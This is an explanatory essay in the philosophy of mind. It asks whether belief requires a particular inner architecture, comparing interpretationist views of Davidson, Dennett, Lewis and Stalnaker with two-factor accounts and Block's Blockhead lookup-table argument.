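# Two-factor theories of belief: must a system have the right inner structure before it can be said to believe anything?

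## Two questions about a possible believer: does it have beliefs, and which ones?

Two-factor theories of belief, in the philosophy of mind, hold that a system has beliefs only if its inner workings are organised in the right way. A separate condition, often one about making sense of the system's behaviour, determines what its beliefs are about. Rival theorists think a system has beliefs if attributing them to it makes sense of its behaviour. The disagreement matters most for creatures and machines that act as if they had beliefs but work very differently inside from humans.

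Even a very simple organism raises two questions about belief. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north slopes downward, so a bacterium that swims where its magnets point ends up in deeper water, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to it. We can ask whether the bacterium believes anything and, if it does, whether it believes that north is this way, that deep water is this way, or that there is less oxygen this way. Someone could feel sure about whether it has beliefs and still not know how to choose among those three.

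According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), the philosopher Fred Dretske held that the bacterium's magnet represents something, because it has the function of indicating where the oxygen-poor water is. But he thought the bacterium has no beliefs in the full sense, since belief requires a complex of such indicators that work together, are acquired partly through associative learning, and are ready to guide behaviour. So a state can be about something without being a belief. Dretske also thought that exactly how rich the complex must be was only a question of terminology. Much of the later debate treats it as a question of fact.

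### Belief, content and vehicle

In this literature, "belief" covers any case of taking something to be so. Ordinary adults believe at every moment that they have heads and that the coffee mug is on the desk, mostly without thinking about it. A belief's propositional content is what the believer takes to be the case, and it is stated in a "that" clause. Galileo believed that the earth moves, and his belief is true if and only if the earth moves. The content would have been the same if he had put it in Italian (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Propositional Attitudes*). Other people can hope or doubt that the earth moves, which are different attitudes to the same content. Desire differs from belief in that an unsatisfied desire is a reason to change the world, while a false belief is a reason to change one's mind.

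A vehicle is the inner state that carries a content. The Stanford entry on belief describes an imaginary robot that behaves like a human being and stores in its memory a machine-language sentence that translates as "the chemical formula for water is H2O". The stored sentence is the vehicle, and it has a location, causes and effects. The content is that the chemical formula for water is H2O, which has no location and would be the same in a robot that used a different code.

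It is easy to mistake features of a belief's content for features of its vehicle. The belief that it is cold and wet cannot be true unless the belief that it is cold is true, but the two beliefs need not share any inner part. An organism could have one detector for cold and a separate detector for cold-and-wet, and the states of the two detectors could have nothing in common. Philosophers also dispute whether each belief even has its own vehicle.

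A state with content is a belief only if it also plays the belief role, which means that perception and inference produce it and that it combines with desires to guide action. A robot might store a sentence about water in a list of common errors, and the stored sentence would not play this role. Suppose a thirsty man has an inner state whose content is that there is a drink in the fridge. The state plays the belief role if he has it because he looked in the fridge earlier, and if it now combines with his thirst to send him to the kitchen. A state with the same content could instead play the role of a desire, and then it would send him to the shop to buy a drink and put it in the fridge. Some philosophers describe a representation that plays the belief role as being in the "belief box", though none of them thinks there is a literal box in the head.

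### Architectural conditions and interpretive fit

An architectural condition is a requirement on how a system works inside that one can state without saying what the system's states are about. A mild condition is that something inside the system play the belief role. Dretske's condition is stronger, requiring many indicators that work together, some of them acquired by learning. An even stronger condition would be that the system think in a language of thought, a hypothesised inner code that builds thoughts from reusable word-like parts. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher most closely associated with the hypothesis, argued that human beings think in such a code. In principle, an engineer with a good enough wiring diagram could check whether a system met such conditions without knowing what it was thinking about.

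Interpretive fit measures how well an assignment of beliefs and desires makes sense of what a system perceives and does. Suppose a woman looks out at a wet street and picks up her umbrella. Her action makes sense if she believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry. It would make just as much sense if she believed that umbrellas attract lightning and wanted to be struck, but nothing she has seen supports that belief, and it is hard to find any reason for that desire. For a good fit, the beliefs and desires must make sense of the action and also be ones that the agent has some reason to have. On the resulting theory, as Pautz summarizes it in the book review *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, the correct assignment is the one that makes the agent most rational, given her perceptual evidence and her dispositions to act.

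The function of the bacterium's magnet seemed to settle its content directly, but Williams (2021), in a short summary of his book *The Metaphysics of Representation*, argues that this simple account doesn't work for belief. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends with the temperature, and each state of the strip represents a range of temperatures because its function is to be produced by temperatures in that range. If the strip bends the wrong amount, the thermostat has malfunctioned. A belief, however, can be false without any malfunction. In Williams's example, Sally believes on good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow. The wall falls, so her belief was false, but nothing in her had malfunctioned. Williams therefore keeps the simple account of functions for perception and intention, and uses rationality to explain the content of the beliefs and desires that come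 between them. Other philosophers hope that a more sophisticated account of functions will cover belief too. A two-factor theorist could take either side, because the architectural condition doesn't specify where content comes from.

### Two ways to hear "structure comes first"

Suppose someone claims that a system must have the right inner structure before we can say it believes anything. This could be a claim about what belief is, or advice about how to find out which systems have beliefs.

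On the constitutive reading, having the structure is part of what it is to have beliefs, so anything that lacks the structure has no beliefs, however it behaves. This applies to every possible creature, not just those on Earth. In *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire*, Pautz (2021) attributes a similarly strong claim to Williams's book, that as a matter of metaphysical necessity, an agent has beliefs only if they correspond one-to-one to inner states that mediate between experience and behaviour. In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) drops the one-to-one requirement but still holds that hidden facts about a thinker's inner workings help determine which interpretation of that thinker is correct.

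On the methodological reading, the claim is that we should check a system's inner structure before attributing beliefs to it. Someone can follow this rule without thinking that structure is part of what belief is. The Stanford entry describes Rudolfo, an alien who arrives by spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic Party activist in the United States. Nobody knows what goes on inside his head, but it still seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. Some philosophers conclude that belief consists in the overall pattern of actual and potential behaviour, and that inner representations matter only so far as they produce that pattern.

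A philosopher who takes this view of Rudolfo can still have excellent reasons to look inside other systems, because the pattern includes potential behaviour, which can't be observed directly. If a stranger answered ten questions about garden snails correctly, and an observer then discovered that he had memorised ten sentences and nothing else, the observer would learn a good deal about how he would handle an eleventh question. The discovery bears on what he believes because it bears on what he would do. If the observer already knew everything he would do, as the story about Rudolfo more or less stipulates in Rudolfo's case, looking inside would add nothing.

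One can also accept the constitutive claim without following the rule. Most philosophers would agree that being water consists in being H2O, but they identify tap water without running a chemical test. Someone who thinks that belief requires a language of thought can likewise attribute beliefs to her neighbours without examining their brains. She thinks the structure makes them believers, and she treats their behaviour as very good evidence that they have it. She has a reason to adopt the rule only when behaviour is weaker evidence of the structure, as with a device designed to copy human behaviour by a different mechanism.

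The two claims also need different kinds of evidence. A single possible believer without the structure, however far-fetched, would refute the constitutive claim. It would barely weaken the rule, which only has to work for systems that investigators are likely to meet. Many cases in which behaviour misled people about inner workings would be good evidence for the rule, but they would not show that belief consists in anything inner. So when a philosopher imagines a strange creature, it helps to ask which claim the creature is meant to test.

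### An older use of "two-factor theory"

In the philosophy of mind, "two-factor theory" more often refers to a theory of content than to the kind of theory of belief discussed in this report. Two-factor theories of content divide it into an inner part, the role that a representation plays in reasoning, and an outer part, the representation's relation to things in the world. Block (1986) defended such a theory in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* and compared it to earlier ones by Hartry Field, Colin McGinn and Brian Loar.

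Much of the motivation for two-factor theories came from Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid its people call "water" is a different chemical compound, XYZ. Block imagines that he and his double on Twin Earth both think that their pants are on fire and that they are standing in front of a pool of water. Both jump in. Their thoughts are about different liquids, so something outside their heads must help to determine what the thoughts are about. But the two jumps have the same explanation, which Block gives in terms of the inner part of content. Conversely, Block (1997) notes in *Semantics, Conceptual Role* that "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" are about the same man, so they can differ only in the inner part of their content.

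Two-factor theorists describe the two factors differently. Block regarded the inner and outer parts as aspects or determinants of meaning, not as kinds of meaning in their own right. As Senor (1992) explains in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*, McGinn identified content with an ordered pair of a truth condition and a role in reasoning. He also took the two to be independent of each other. Toribio (1997), in *Twin Pleas*, mainly criticizes this independence claim and calls these theories "dual factor". According to Pitt, in *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, Loar gave a single belief two kinds of content: a psychological content that depends on how the person conceives of things, and a social content that depends on what the words mean in the person's community.

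These theories all use both factors to explain which content a belief has. In the kind of two-factor account relevant to inner structure, an architectural condition decides whether a state is a belief, and a separate condition decides its content. The content itself need not have two parts. Field made a similar division in 1978 when he separated a thinker's relation to an inner sentence from the meaning of that sentence. Following a distinction in Block's encyclopedia entry, one can say that a state's role makes it a belief and not a desire, without also saying that its role makes it the belief that snow melts and not the belief that grass grows.

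Fodor's case shows how far apart the two senses are. Pautz describes him as telling a "two-part story" about belief, with an inner sentence in the belief box and then a separate theory of what the sentence means. That makes Fodor a two-factor theorist in the structural sense. He was also a persistent critic of two-factor theories in the older sense, on the ground that their two factors could come apart. (The two-factor theory of delusion, a psychological hypothesis about how delusional beliefs arise, has nothing to do with either.)

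Philosophers hold three main positions on whether a believer must have a particular inner structure. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs the best interpretation assigns to it. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* lists Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and David Lewis among the view's central figures in the 1970s and 1980s. Two-factor theorists hold that a system must first meet an architectural condition to have beliefs, and that something further, such as interpretive fit, then determines their content. A third group, including Pautz, holds that hidden processing makes no difference to what someone believes, because facts about behaviour, conscious experience, inner speech and accepted sentences already settle it.

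## The view that interpretation alone settles belief

Interpretationists such as Davidson and Dennett deny that a being needs any particular internal organisation to think. Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, imagines human explorers who land on a planet called Analog and find creatures that seem to have beliefs and desires. For an interpretationist, enough behaviour of the right kind makes the creatures thinkers, and is not just evidence that they think. Interpretationists disagree about how much behaviour is needed and what kind.

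### Starting from sentences and starting from behaviour

Davidson begins with a speaker whose language nobody else understands. An interpreter can notice which sentences the speaker, Karl, accepts as true, and in what circumstances. For example, he might accept "es regnet" mostly when rain is falling near him. She can't use his beliefs as evidence for what he means because, as Davidson (1974) argues in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning*, she won't know in detail what he believes and intends unless she understands his language. So she has to work out his meanings and his beliefs together. Karl is usually right about the weather if "es regnet" means that it is raining, but almost always wrong if it means that the sun is shining.

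Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should prefer the first translation. More generally, she should choose the interpretation that makes Karl most intelligible as a rational agent, which will make most of his beliefs true and consistent with each other. According to Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, Davidson thought that anyone who ignored charity would not be attributing beliefs at all, so even a better-informed interpreter could not drop it. He also thought that a fully informed interpreter, whose information includes nothing about the speaker's brain, could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker means, and that "the same goes for what the speaker believes".

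Dennett doesn't need his believers to speak. If you are playing chess against a computer, predicting its next move from the physics of its circuits or the details of its program would be far too complicated in practice. It is much easier to treat the computer as an intelligent opponent that wants to win and will pick a good move, a method Dennett calls the intentional stance. As Byrne explains in *Interpretivism*, Dennett later turned the method into a definition, on which a system believes something if and only if it "occurs as a belief in the best (most predictive) interpretation". The interpreter uses the system's behaviour and surroundings as data. Cameron quotes Dennett's description of his theory as "maximally neutral about the internal structures" that make rational behaviour possible.

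In *True Believers*, Dennett argues that beliefs are more than a convenience for observers who can't do the physics, because an observer who could do all the physics would still miss something. He imagines Martians who predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. The broker could have placed the same order with quite different movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. If the Martians don't see what all these possible movements have in common, they miss a real pattern. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that data contain a pattern if someone could describe them more briefly than by listing every item, even if the shorter description contains some errors. On his view, beliefs and desires let us describe behaviour in this way.

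Davidson and Dennett can disagree about actual people. Curry describes a parishioner who attends mass every Sunday and recites the creed, but tells her Bible study group that she isn't so sure about Easter. Her priest thinks she believes in the resurrection and her deacon thinks she doesn't. Davidson would say that at least one of them is mistaken, because he thinks two ideal interpretations can differ only as Fahrenheit and Celsius readings of the same temperature do. Dennett would say that if the priest and the deacon predict her behaviour equally well over the long run, there is no further fact about what she believes. Dennett's answer seems more natural in this case, but it would be much less attractive if such ties were common.

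### Dropping the interpreter

Byrne precisely states the view he finds in both authors. A subject x believes that p if and only if an ideal interpreter with the right information, if there were one, would tend to credit x with that belief. Every statement of this form is meant to be a priori, or knowable by reflection alone. The interpreter can't start out knowing x's beliefs and desires, since that would make the claim trivial.

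Byrne thinks the view is false. In one of his counterexamples, you are walking alone in a forest, thinking about philosophy, when you glimpse a rabbit in the grass. For a moment you believe there is a rabbit ahead, but you show no sign of having seen it, and by the end of the walk you have forgotten it. An interpreter who knew only what you actually did would have no reason to attribute the belief to you. But you did have it, and if you had met a rabbit hunter a minute later, you might have told him about the rabbit.

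The obvious repair is to include what people would do as well as what they actually do. Cameron proposes that someone is interpretable as having a thought if her actual situation provides enough evidence of it, or if at least one suitable alternative situation would. Meeting the hunter would presumably count as such a situation. Byrne considers a similar repair and objects that no ordinary person or anthropologist knows that much about what someone would have done. He is right, but his objection only matters if the ideal interpreter is supposed to be an improved version of one of us.

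In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) supposes that we know every physical fact about Karl and asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He sometimes speaks of a "mighty knower" who works this out, but only to dramatise the problem. Byrne therefore says that Lewis is not an interpretivist in Byrne's sense, and adds that none of his own objections assumes that mental states could vary while dispositions to behave stayed the same. Lewis is still an interpretationist in the broader sense, because he thinks that Karl has whatever beliefs the best overall assignment of attitudes gives him.

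Lewis relies mainly on two principles to assign beliefs and desires. The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's attitudes give him good reasons for his behaviour. Lewis states this in terms of decision theory: given Karl's beliefs and desires, what he did should have the highest expected utility of all the things he could have done. "Behaviour" here means bodily movement. The interpreter can start from the fact that Karl's fingers moved along a certain path, but not from the fact that he signed a cheque, since signing a cheque already involves intending to sign it.

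Under Lewis's Principle of Charity, if Karl has been misled, we should attribute to him the mistakes we would have made in his place, rather than require him to agree with us. Lewis suggests that some common method of reasoning should lead roughly to our beliefs from our evidence, and roughly to Karl's beliefs from his. He suggests something similar about basic values, but allows that Karl's training may have affected both his reasoning and his tastes, such as whether he likes raw eel.

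Although Lewis's data include everything inside Karl's head, these principles mention only Karl's movements and his history of evidence. Lewis limited them deliberately, because he thought that everyone shares the concept of belief, so the theory that defines it must consist of common-sense platitudes. He thought that adding scientific discoveries about the brain would be "changing the subject". He also thought that Davidson's method paid too much attention to language. In Lewis's preferred method, the interpreter treats speech as one more kind of behaviour and works out Karl's beliefs and desires before working out what his words mean.

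Robert Stalnaker gives a simpler definition in *Inquiry* (1984). On his account, Karl believes that p if and only if he is disposed to do things that would generally get him what he wants, supposing that p is true and that his other beliefs are too. He desires that p if and only if he is disposed to do things that would generally make p true, supposing that his beliefs are correct. An interpreter therefore starts with an agent's dispositions to act and assigns beliefs and desires on which those actions would succeed if the beliefs were true. Like Lewis, Stalnaker leaves open what kind of mechanism produces these dispositions.

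### A whole person at a time

Lewis and Stalnaker attribute beliefs to the whole person, rather than assigning the belief that it is raining to one part of Karl's brain and the belief that dogs bark to another. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, describes a scheme of interpretation that takes a person's total physical state at a moment and returns all the attitudes the person has at that moment. The best scheme is the one that does best over all members of a kind, at all times and in a range of situations they might have been in.

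Such a scheme doesn't require the belief that it is raining to have its own vehicle, as Stalnaker's account of content shows. He represents what someone believes by the set of possible situations that she hasn't ruled out. If it is cold and raining in all of them, she believes that it is cold, that it is raining, and that it is both, and she has all three beliefs by being in one overall state.

Lewis (1994) makes a similar point about maps in *Reduction of Mind*. One can tear a single sentence out of a page, such as "Collingwood is east of Fitzroy", but one cannot tear that fact about the two Melbourne suburbs, by itself, out of a street map. Any piece that shows it will also show something about the suburbs' shapes, sizes and shared border. If the mind represents the world as a map does, "beliefs" is a misleading plural, and "you have beliefs the way you have the blues, or the mumps". Karl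 could still go east because he believes that Collingwood is there, but the cause would be the whole map rather than a separate state with only that content.

Lewis thought that common sense rightly leaves open whether the mind works like a map or like a set of sentences, and he didn't claim to know that it works like a map. In his postscript, he even recommends identifying certain attitudes with certain partial physical states. His view therefore allows each belief to have its own inner state, but doesn't require it.

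Lewis does think inner states matter in unusual cases, and he gives the example of a pocket calculator. In a normal Texas Instruments 58C, a certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 stored in register 17. Suppose a defective 58C gets into the same state, but without the usual effects. Lewis says the number is still in register 17, because that is what the state means on the best interpretation of 58Cs in general. In the same way, Karl might believe he is a fool because he is in the state that normally plays the role of that belief in human beings, even if nothing in his own behaviour suggests it. So two people with different histories or different kinds of brain could behave alike but believe different things.

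Lewis's official view also assumes more about the inside of the head than Dennett's does. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis says the interpreter assigns content to states that have the right causal relations to each other, to behaviour and to the things that stimulate the senses. This is a mild architectural condition, since something in Karl has to play the belief role. Lewis says these states are probably brain states and may or may not resemble a language, but that their nature is "beside the point".

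### Why ask so little of the inside?

People have been good at attributing beliefs to each other for thousands of years without knowing any neuroscience. This would be surprising if a belief were a particular kind of brain structure. But the earlier comparison with water weakens this argument, since people could recognise water long before anyone knew it was H2O.

Lewis has a better argument, which is that common sense defines belief by what it does. He thinks that in common-sense psychology we identify each mental state by how it typically arises from perception and other mental states, and by how it typically affects behaviour. Scientists have to find out what sort of state does this. They had to do the same for water, but "water" names whatever the stuff in our lakes turned out to be, whereas Lewis thinks that different states could do the job of belief in different creatures. He says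 that neural activity, currents on a silicon chip or a huge assemblage of beer cans could in principle play a mental state's causal role. If some other kind of state did the job of belief in Martians, that state would be belief for them, and it would be a kind of chauvinism to say that they had no beliefs because they lacked neurons.

The appeal to Martians works very well against the condition that believers have neurons, but less well against the condition that they have a language of thought. Someone who requires a language of thought can accept believers made of silicon or beer cans, as long as the parts are organised in the right way. To defeat that condition, an interpretationist needs creatures that are organised differently, not just made of different materials, and it must be plausible that those creatures have beliefs.

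### Two explanations of an umbrella

Interpretationists who ignore what happens inside the head have fewer facts for choosing between interpretations. Suppose Ann sees dark clouds and takes her umbrella. The obvious explanation is that she expects rain and wants to stay dry. The table gives this explanation in numbers, next to a deviant interpretation that swaps the entries for rain and dry weather.

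| | Ordinary: rain | Ordinary: dry | Deviant: rain | Deviant: dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely Ann thinks it is | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Value to her with an umbrella | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Value to her without one | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

On the ordinary interpretation, the expected value of taking the umbrella is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8, or 6.4, and the expected value of leaving it at home is 2. The deviant interpretation gives the same totals. It describes a woman who expects a dry day, hates being under a dry sky without an umbrella and would love to get soaked. Both interpretations predict that she will take the umbrella.

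In this case, more behaviour would show which interpretation is right. When the rain starts, Ann will put up her umbrella if the ordinary interpretation is right and put it away if the deviant one is. But Lewis shows how to construct deviant interpretations that no amount of behaviour could rule out. He assumes that an interpretation assigns a probability and a value to every possible world, that is, to every complete way things could be. The interpretation fits Ann if, whatever evidence she might get, she would then do something with at least as high an expected value as any alternative. If we swap the probabilities and values of two possible worlds that are exactly alike in everything Ann ever perceives and does, the new interpretation will fit her just as well as the old one.

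Imagine two worlds in which Ann takes her umbrella, it rains and she gets home dry. In one, the streets that she never visits again stay intact. In the other, they burn down and she never hears about it. The ordinary interpretation might give the first world a probability of 9% and a value of 10, and the second a probability of 1% and a value of −50. Together they have a probability of 10% and contribute 0.4 to her expected value. If we swap the two worlds' probabilities and values, Ann thinks the fire is nine times as likely as its absence, and she prefers it, but both totals stay the same. Nothing Ann could learn would separate the two worlds, so the swap can't affect any of her choices. Asking her about the streets wouldn't help either, because although she would say they were fine, the interpreter hasn't yet worked out what her words mean.

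Charity rules out the deviant interpretation. Ann has seen nothing that would lead a reasonable person to expect the fire, and it is hard to see why she would want it. But charity only helps if there is a fact about what it is reasonable to conclude from one's evidence. Suppose we call weather "rainshine" if it is rain before today or sunshine from today onwards. Whenever Ann has seen dark clouds in the past, rain has followed, and so has rainshine. Someone who thinks she now expects sunshine could claim she learned this from experience, by noticing that dark clouds bring rainshine.

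Lewis answers that rain is a more natural property than rainshine. Rainy days resemble each other in a way that rainshine days don't, whatever words we have for them. A reasonable person learns to expect rain, and charity requires us to treat Ann as reasonable. She could in principle have a strange belief about rainshine, but only if she said or did something that the ordinary interpretation couldn't easily explain. Lewis thinks the preference for natural properties is part of what it is for a mental state to have one content rather than another, and not just a tendency that human beings happen to have.

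Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, thinks it would be hard to deny that some ways of grouping things are more natural than others, but he is sceptical about Lewis's theory as a whole. Lewis worked out the role of naturalness in most detail for language, where the interpreter has to find properties for words to refer to. If there may be no words in the head, Stalnaker doesn't see how the same theory could apply to thought. Lewis's remarks on charity are at least a partial reply, since they apply naturalness directly to what people believe and want. Stalnaker's own solution, in *Inquiry*, was to add a causal condition. Roughly, for a state of Ann's to be the belief that it is raining, it has to be one she would be in, under good conditions, only because it is raining. The state that sends her to the umbrella stand meets this condition for rain but not for sunshine.

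Lewis was confident that some solution existed. If anyone proved that two different interpretations satisfied all the known constraints perfectly, he would conclude that we hadn't found all the constraints. I think this is reasonable, given how sure we are that Ann doesn't want the streets to burn. But it also means an interpretationist has no general reason to refuse new constraints, and someone might propose one about what goes on inside Ann's head.

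### Thermostats and further conditions

One worry about interpretationism is that deviant interpretations give a believer the wrong beliefs. Another is that the theory gives beliefs to things that have none. We can predict a thermostat's behaviour quite well by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that the room is too cold and that the boiler will warm it. If being predictable in this way is enough for belief, then thermostats have beliefs, and many philosophers take this to refute the theory.

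In *True Believers*, Dennett considers whether a lectern or a thermostat has beliefs. Someone could say that the lectern stays where it is because it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett answers that this tells us nothing about the lectern's behaviour that we didn't already know, so it gives us no reason to attribute beliefs to it. This objection doesn't fully apply to the thermostat, and Dennett accepts that we can attribute a handful of beliefs to it. But he thinks that these beliefs are barely about anything in particular, because the same device could control the level of water in a tank if someone connected it differently.

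Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. We could give it several ways of detecting the temperature, eyes to see whether people in the room are shivering, and the ability to order fuel when it runs low. With each addition, there would be fewer other situations in which the device could work, and more reason to say that it has beliefs about heat, rooms and fuel. Dennett thinks real belief doesn't suddenly appear at any point in this process. The improved thermostat would need a complicated inside to do all this, and he expects us to call some of its inner states representations. But we would call them that because the intentional stance works so well on the device, not because we had found representations first and inferred beliefs from them.

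Whether this is a good reply depends on how sure one is that a simple thermostat believes nothing. Someone who finds that obvious will think that Dennett has accepted the objection. But the objection doesn't clearly favour an architectural condition. An interpretationist could require a much richer pattern of behaviour, and deny beliefs to the thermostat because it does so little.

A system with rich behaviour and a strange inside is a harder case for interpretationists. Byrne mentions the possibility that someone who seems perfectly normal is a hollow shell controlled from Mars. If we think such a thing would have no beliefs, we could let the ideal interpreter take facts of this kind into account. Byrne points out that this is consistent with the general idea of interpretationism, although neither Davidson nor Dennett thinks the interpreter needs to look inside anyone's head.

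William Child's *Causality, Interpretation and the Mind* (1994) distinguishes pure interpretationism from interpretationism supplemented by further conditions. Pure interpretationists think that being interpretable in the right way is enough for having beliefs. Cameron defends a view of this kind and accepts the consequence that a puppet run from Mars has thoughts, as does Blockhead, Block's imagined machine that looks up all its responses in a giant table. Those who supplement interpretationism think interpretability is necessary but not enough. The further condition could concern a system's history, for instance that it learned to behave as it does. If the condition concerns how the system works inside, the result is a two-factor account. Williams's version of interpretationism allows hidden inner workings to help determine what someone believes, while superficialists such as Eric Schwitzgebel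 give them no role.

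## Machines that behave like thinkers: the argument for looking inside

Philosophers who add a condition about inner workings to interpretationism usually appeal to Blockhead, a machine that looks up everything it says in a giant table. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block used it to argue for a doctrine he called psychologism, which holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. By "intelligence" he meant the possession of thought or reason, which dull people also have. The philosopher Frank Jackson named the machine, according to Pautz and Stoljar's *Introduction* to a book about Block's work.

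Block argued against a descendant of the Turing test. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block thought people were poor judges of whether a machine thinks. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words like "father" and replying with a stock question. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

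So Block replaced the judge with a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He granted for the sake of argument that someone could define "sensible" without presupposing thought. He spoke of a capacity so that the definition would cover people who are paralysed or only pretending to be stupid. Block's machine is supposed to pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. It is hard to see how anything could do this, although an actor can pretend to be in pain without feeling any.

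### How the machine answers

Two parties who take turns typing one sentence each can have only finitely many different conversations in an hour, because there are only finitely many sentences anyone could type in that time. In principle, a large team could record every conversation in which the second party's replies make sense, including nonsense replies when the first party asks for nonsense. To make the replies convincing, the team could imagine a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, and write what she might say.

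When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types out the fourth. Block also describes a version in which the team writes only one reply to each opening remark, then one reply to each remark the judge might make next, and so on. The table then forms a tree, and each conversation follows one path through it.

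Suppose the judge asks Aunt Bertha about her family and reads that her sister Mabel died last spring. If he later asks how Mabel is, the machine won't reply that she is very well, because it searches the table for the whole conversation so far, and the team kept only conversations that make sense from beginning to end. A person would avoid the mistake by remembering that Mabel was dead, but the machine avoids it because a conversation that mentions her death leads to a different place in the table from one that doesn't.

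Unlike the stranger with his ten memorised sentences about garden snails, Blockhead has a reply to every question the judge could ask. Someone who knew all those replies could learn nothing more about its behaviour by opening it up. Block admits that answering sensibly isn't quite the same as answering as a real person would, but the team could use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out what she would say.

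Dennett and Davidson are interested in what believers do as well as what they type, so Block extends the example to a robot. He imagines Martians whose eyes send their brains a series of black-and-white dot pictures, like newspaper photographs. Nobody would deny that the Martians could think just because their eyes worked this way. There are only finitely many such pictures, so only finitely many sequences of them can occur in a given time. A team could in principle list every sequence that a robot with such eyes might receive and write down a suitable movement for each stage. The robot would then act as sensibly as a person in every situation.

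Block's argument has three steps:

1. If the capacity to respond sensibly is enough for intelligence, then Blockhead is intelligent.
2. Blockhead is not intelligent. Once we know how it produces its replies, we can see that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
3. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He claims only that at least one way of producing behaviour, looking it up in a table, is incompatible with intelligence, so intelligent beings could still work in different ways. Suppose we traded with Martians, published in their journals and enjoyed their films, and then discovered that their minds solved problems by quite different methods from ours. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to decide that they had never been intelligent.

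### From intelligence to belief

Many philosophers now apply the example to belief. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, says that Block's table might have all our behavioural dispositions but none of our beliefs. Pautz and Stoljar think the example threatens any theory on which two subjects with the same behavioural dispositions must have the same psychology, and they count Davidson's and Dennett's theories of belief among these theories.

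The claim that Block's machine has no beliefs goes further than his main conclusion, which is that it isn't intelligent. Block suggests that being intelligent plausibly consists in having beliefs, desires and other mental states that change in certain ways in response to each other and to the senses. If so, a system could have beliefs but not be intelligent, because those beliefs didn't interact properly. Block says in a footnote that his machine has no mental states at all, but its lack of intelligence isn't enough to show this.

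In one of Block's own examples, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, but he is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other, a trick he read about in a comic book. This shows that Jones has no great talent for chess, but he still believes that one of his opponents has just moved a bishop. The example is therefore a good reason not to credit Blockhead with the cleverness of its replies, but a much weaker reason to deny that it believes anything.

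A better argument for that denial starts from the belief role. If Aunt Bertha believes that Mabel is dead, that one belief can help to explain why she cries over a photograph, cancels Mabel's newspaper and corrects a nephew who asks after her. In a robot that ran on a table, each of these actions would have its own entry. The only inner state common to all three would be something like the robot's whole history so far, which also determines everything else it does. So, plausibly, no part of the robot is its belief that Mabel is dead. But an interpretationist who attributes beliefs to whole persons can agree with that and still ask why the robot as a whole doesn't believe it.

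Block thought that older arguments had already refuted behaviourist theories of belief, because what someone does depends on all her attitudes together. Someone who wants an ice cream won't reach for one if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease. But interpretationists accept that behaviour depends on attitudes in combination, so they assign beliefs and desires together. An objection to their view requires an example of something that behaves exactly like a believer but has no beliefs.

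### The size of the table

Nobody could build Blockhead. Suppose the judge can choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, and the team writes one reply to each.

| Turns taken by the judge | Paths through the table |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000, or 10^3 |
| 2 | 1,000,000, or 10^6 |
| 5 | 10^15 |
| 10 | 10^30 |
| 20 | 10^60 |

The last figure is 1,000 multiplied by itself twenty times. The Earth contains roughly 10^50 atoms, so even if the team could store each path in a single atom, they would need several billion Earths. And 1,000 is a very small number of possible remarks. Block considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, and supposes that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. This gives 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree would be smaller, because only the judge's fifty sentences would create new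 branches, but it would still have 10^750 paths.

An interpretationist could use these numbers to argue that our intuitions about Blockhead are weak evidence. People who try to imagine it may be picturing a large filing cabinet, which would run out of replies within minutes. Everything we know of that can hold a long and varied conversation does a great deal of processing, so we have no experience of judging anything like Blockhead. Cameron suggests that some people may also be confusing the intuition that such a thinker couldn't exist with the intuition that the machine wouldn't be a thinker if it existed.

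Block answers that his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is, so a merely conceivable machine is enough to refute them. Although Cameron is an interpretationist, she agrees that interpretationists shouldn't dismiss the case as impossible. On their view, the concept of thought has nothing to do with the physical processes inside a thinker, so it would be odd if it depended on how much information could physically fit there.

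Block also tries to make the machine seem more feasible. Ordinary people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them could combine a smaller table with tricks like Weizenbaum's. Restricting the vocabulary, for example to the 850 words of Basic English, would also help. But he admits that these measures only postpone the explosion in the table's size.

The reply from impossibility should make us less confident in the intuition about Blockhead, but it doesn't explain the intuition away, since people react the same way to tables that are easy to build. Fewer than 6,000 positions can arise in noughts and crosses, and a program that looks up a move for each of them never loses. Few people would say that it plans ahead. An interpretationist can answer that this program does too little for us to attribute plans to it, and that we can't tell how we would react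 to a table that did everything. That seems fair, and it makes Block's second step less secure than his comparison with a toaster suggests.

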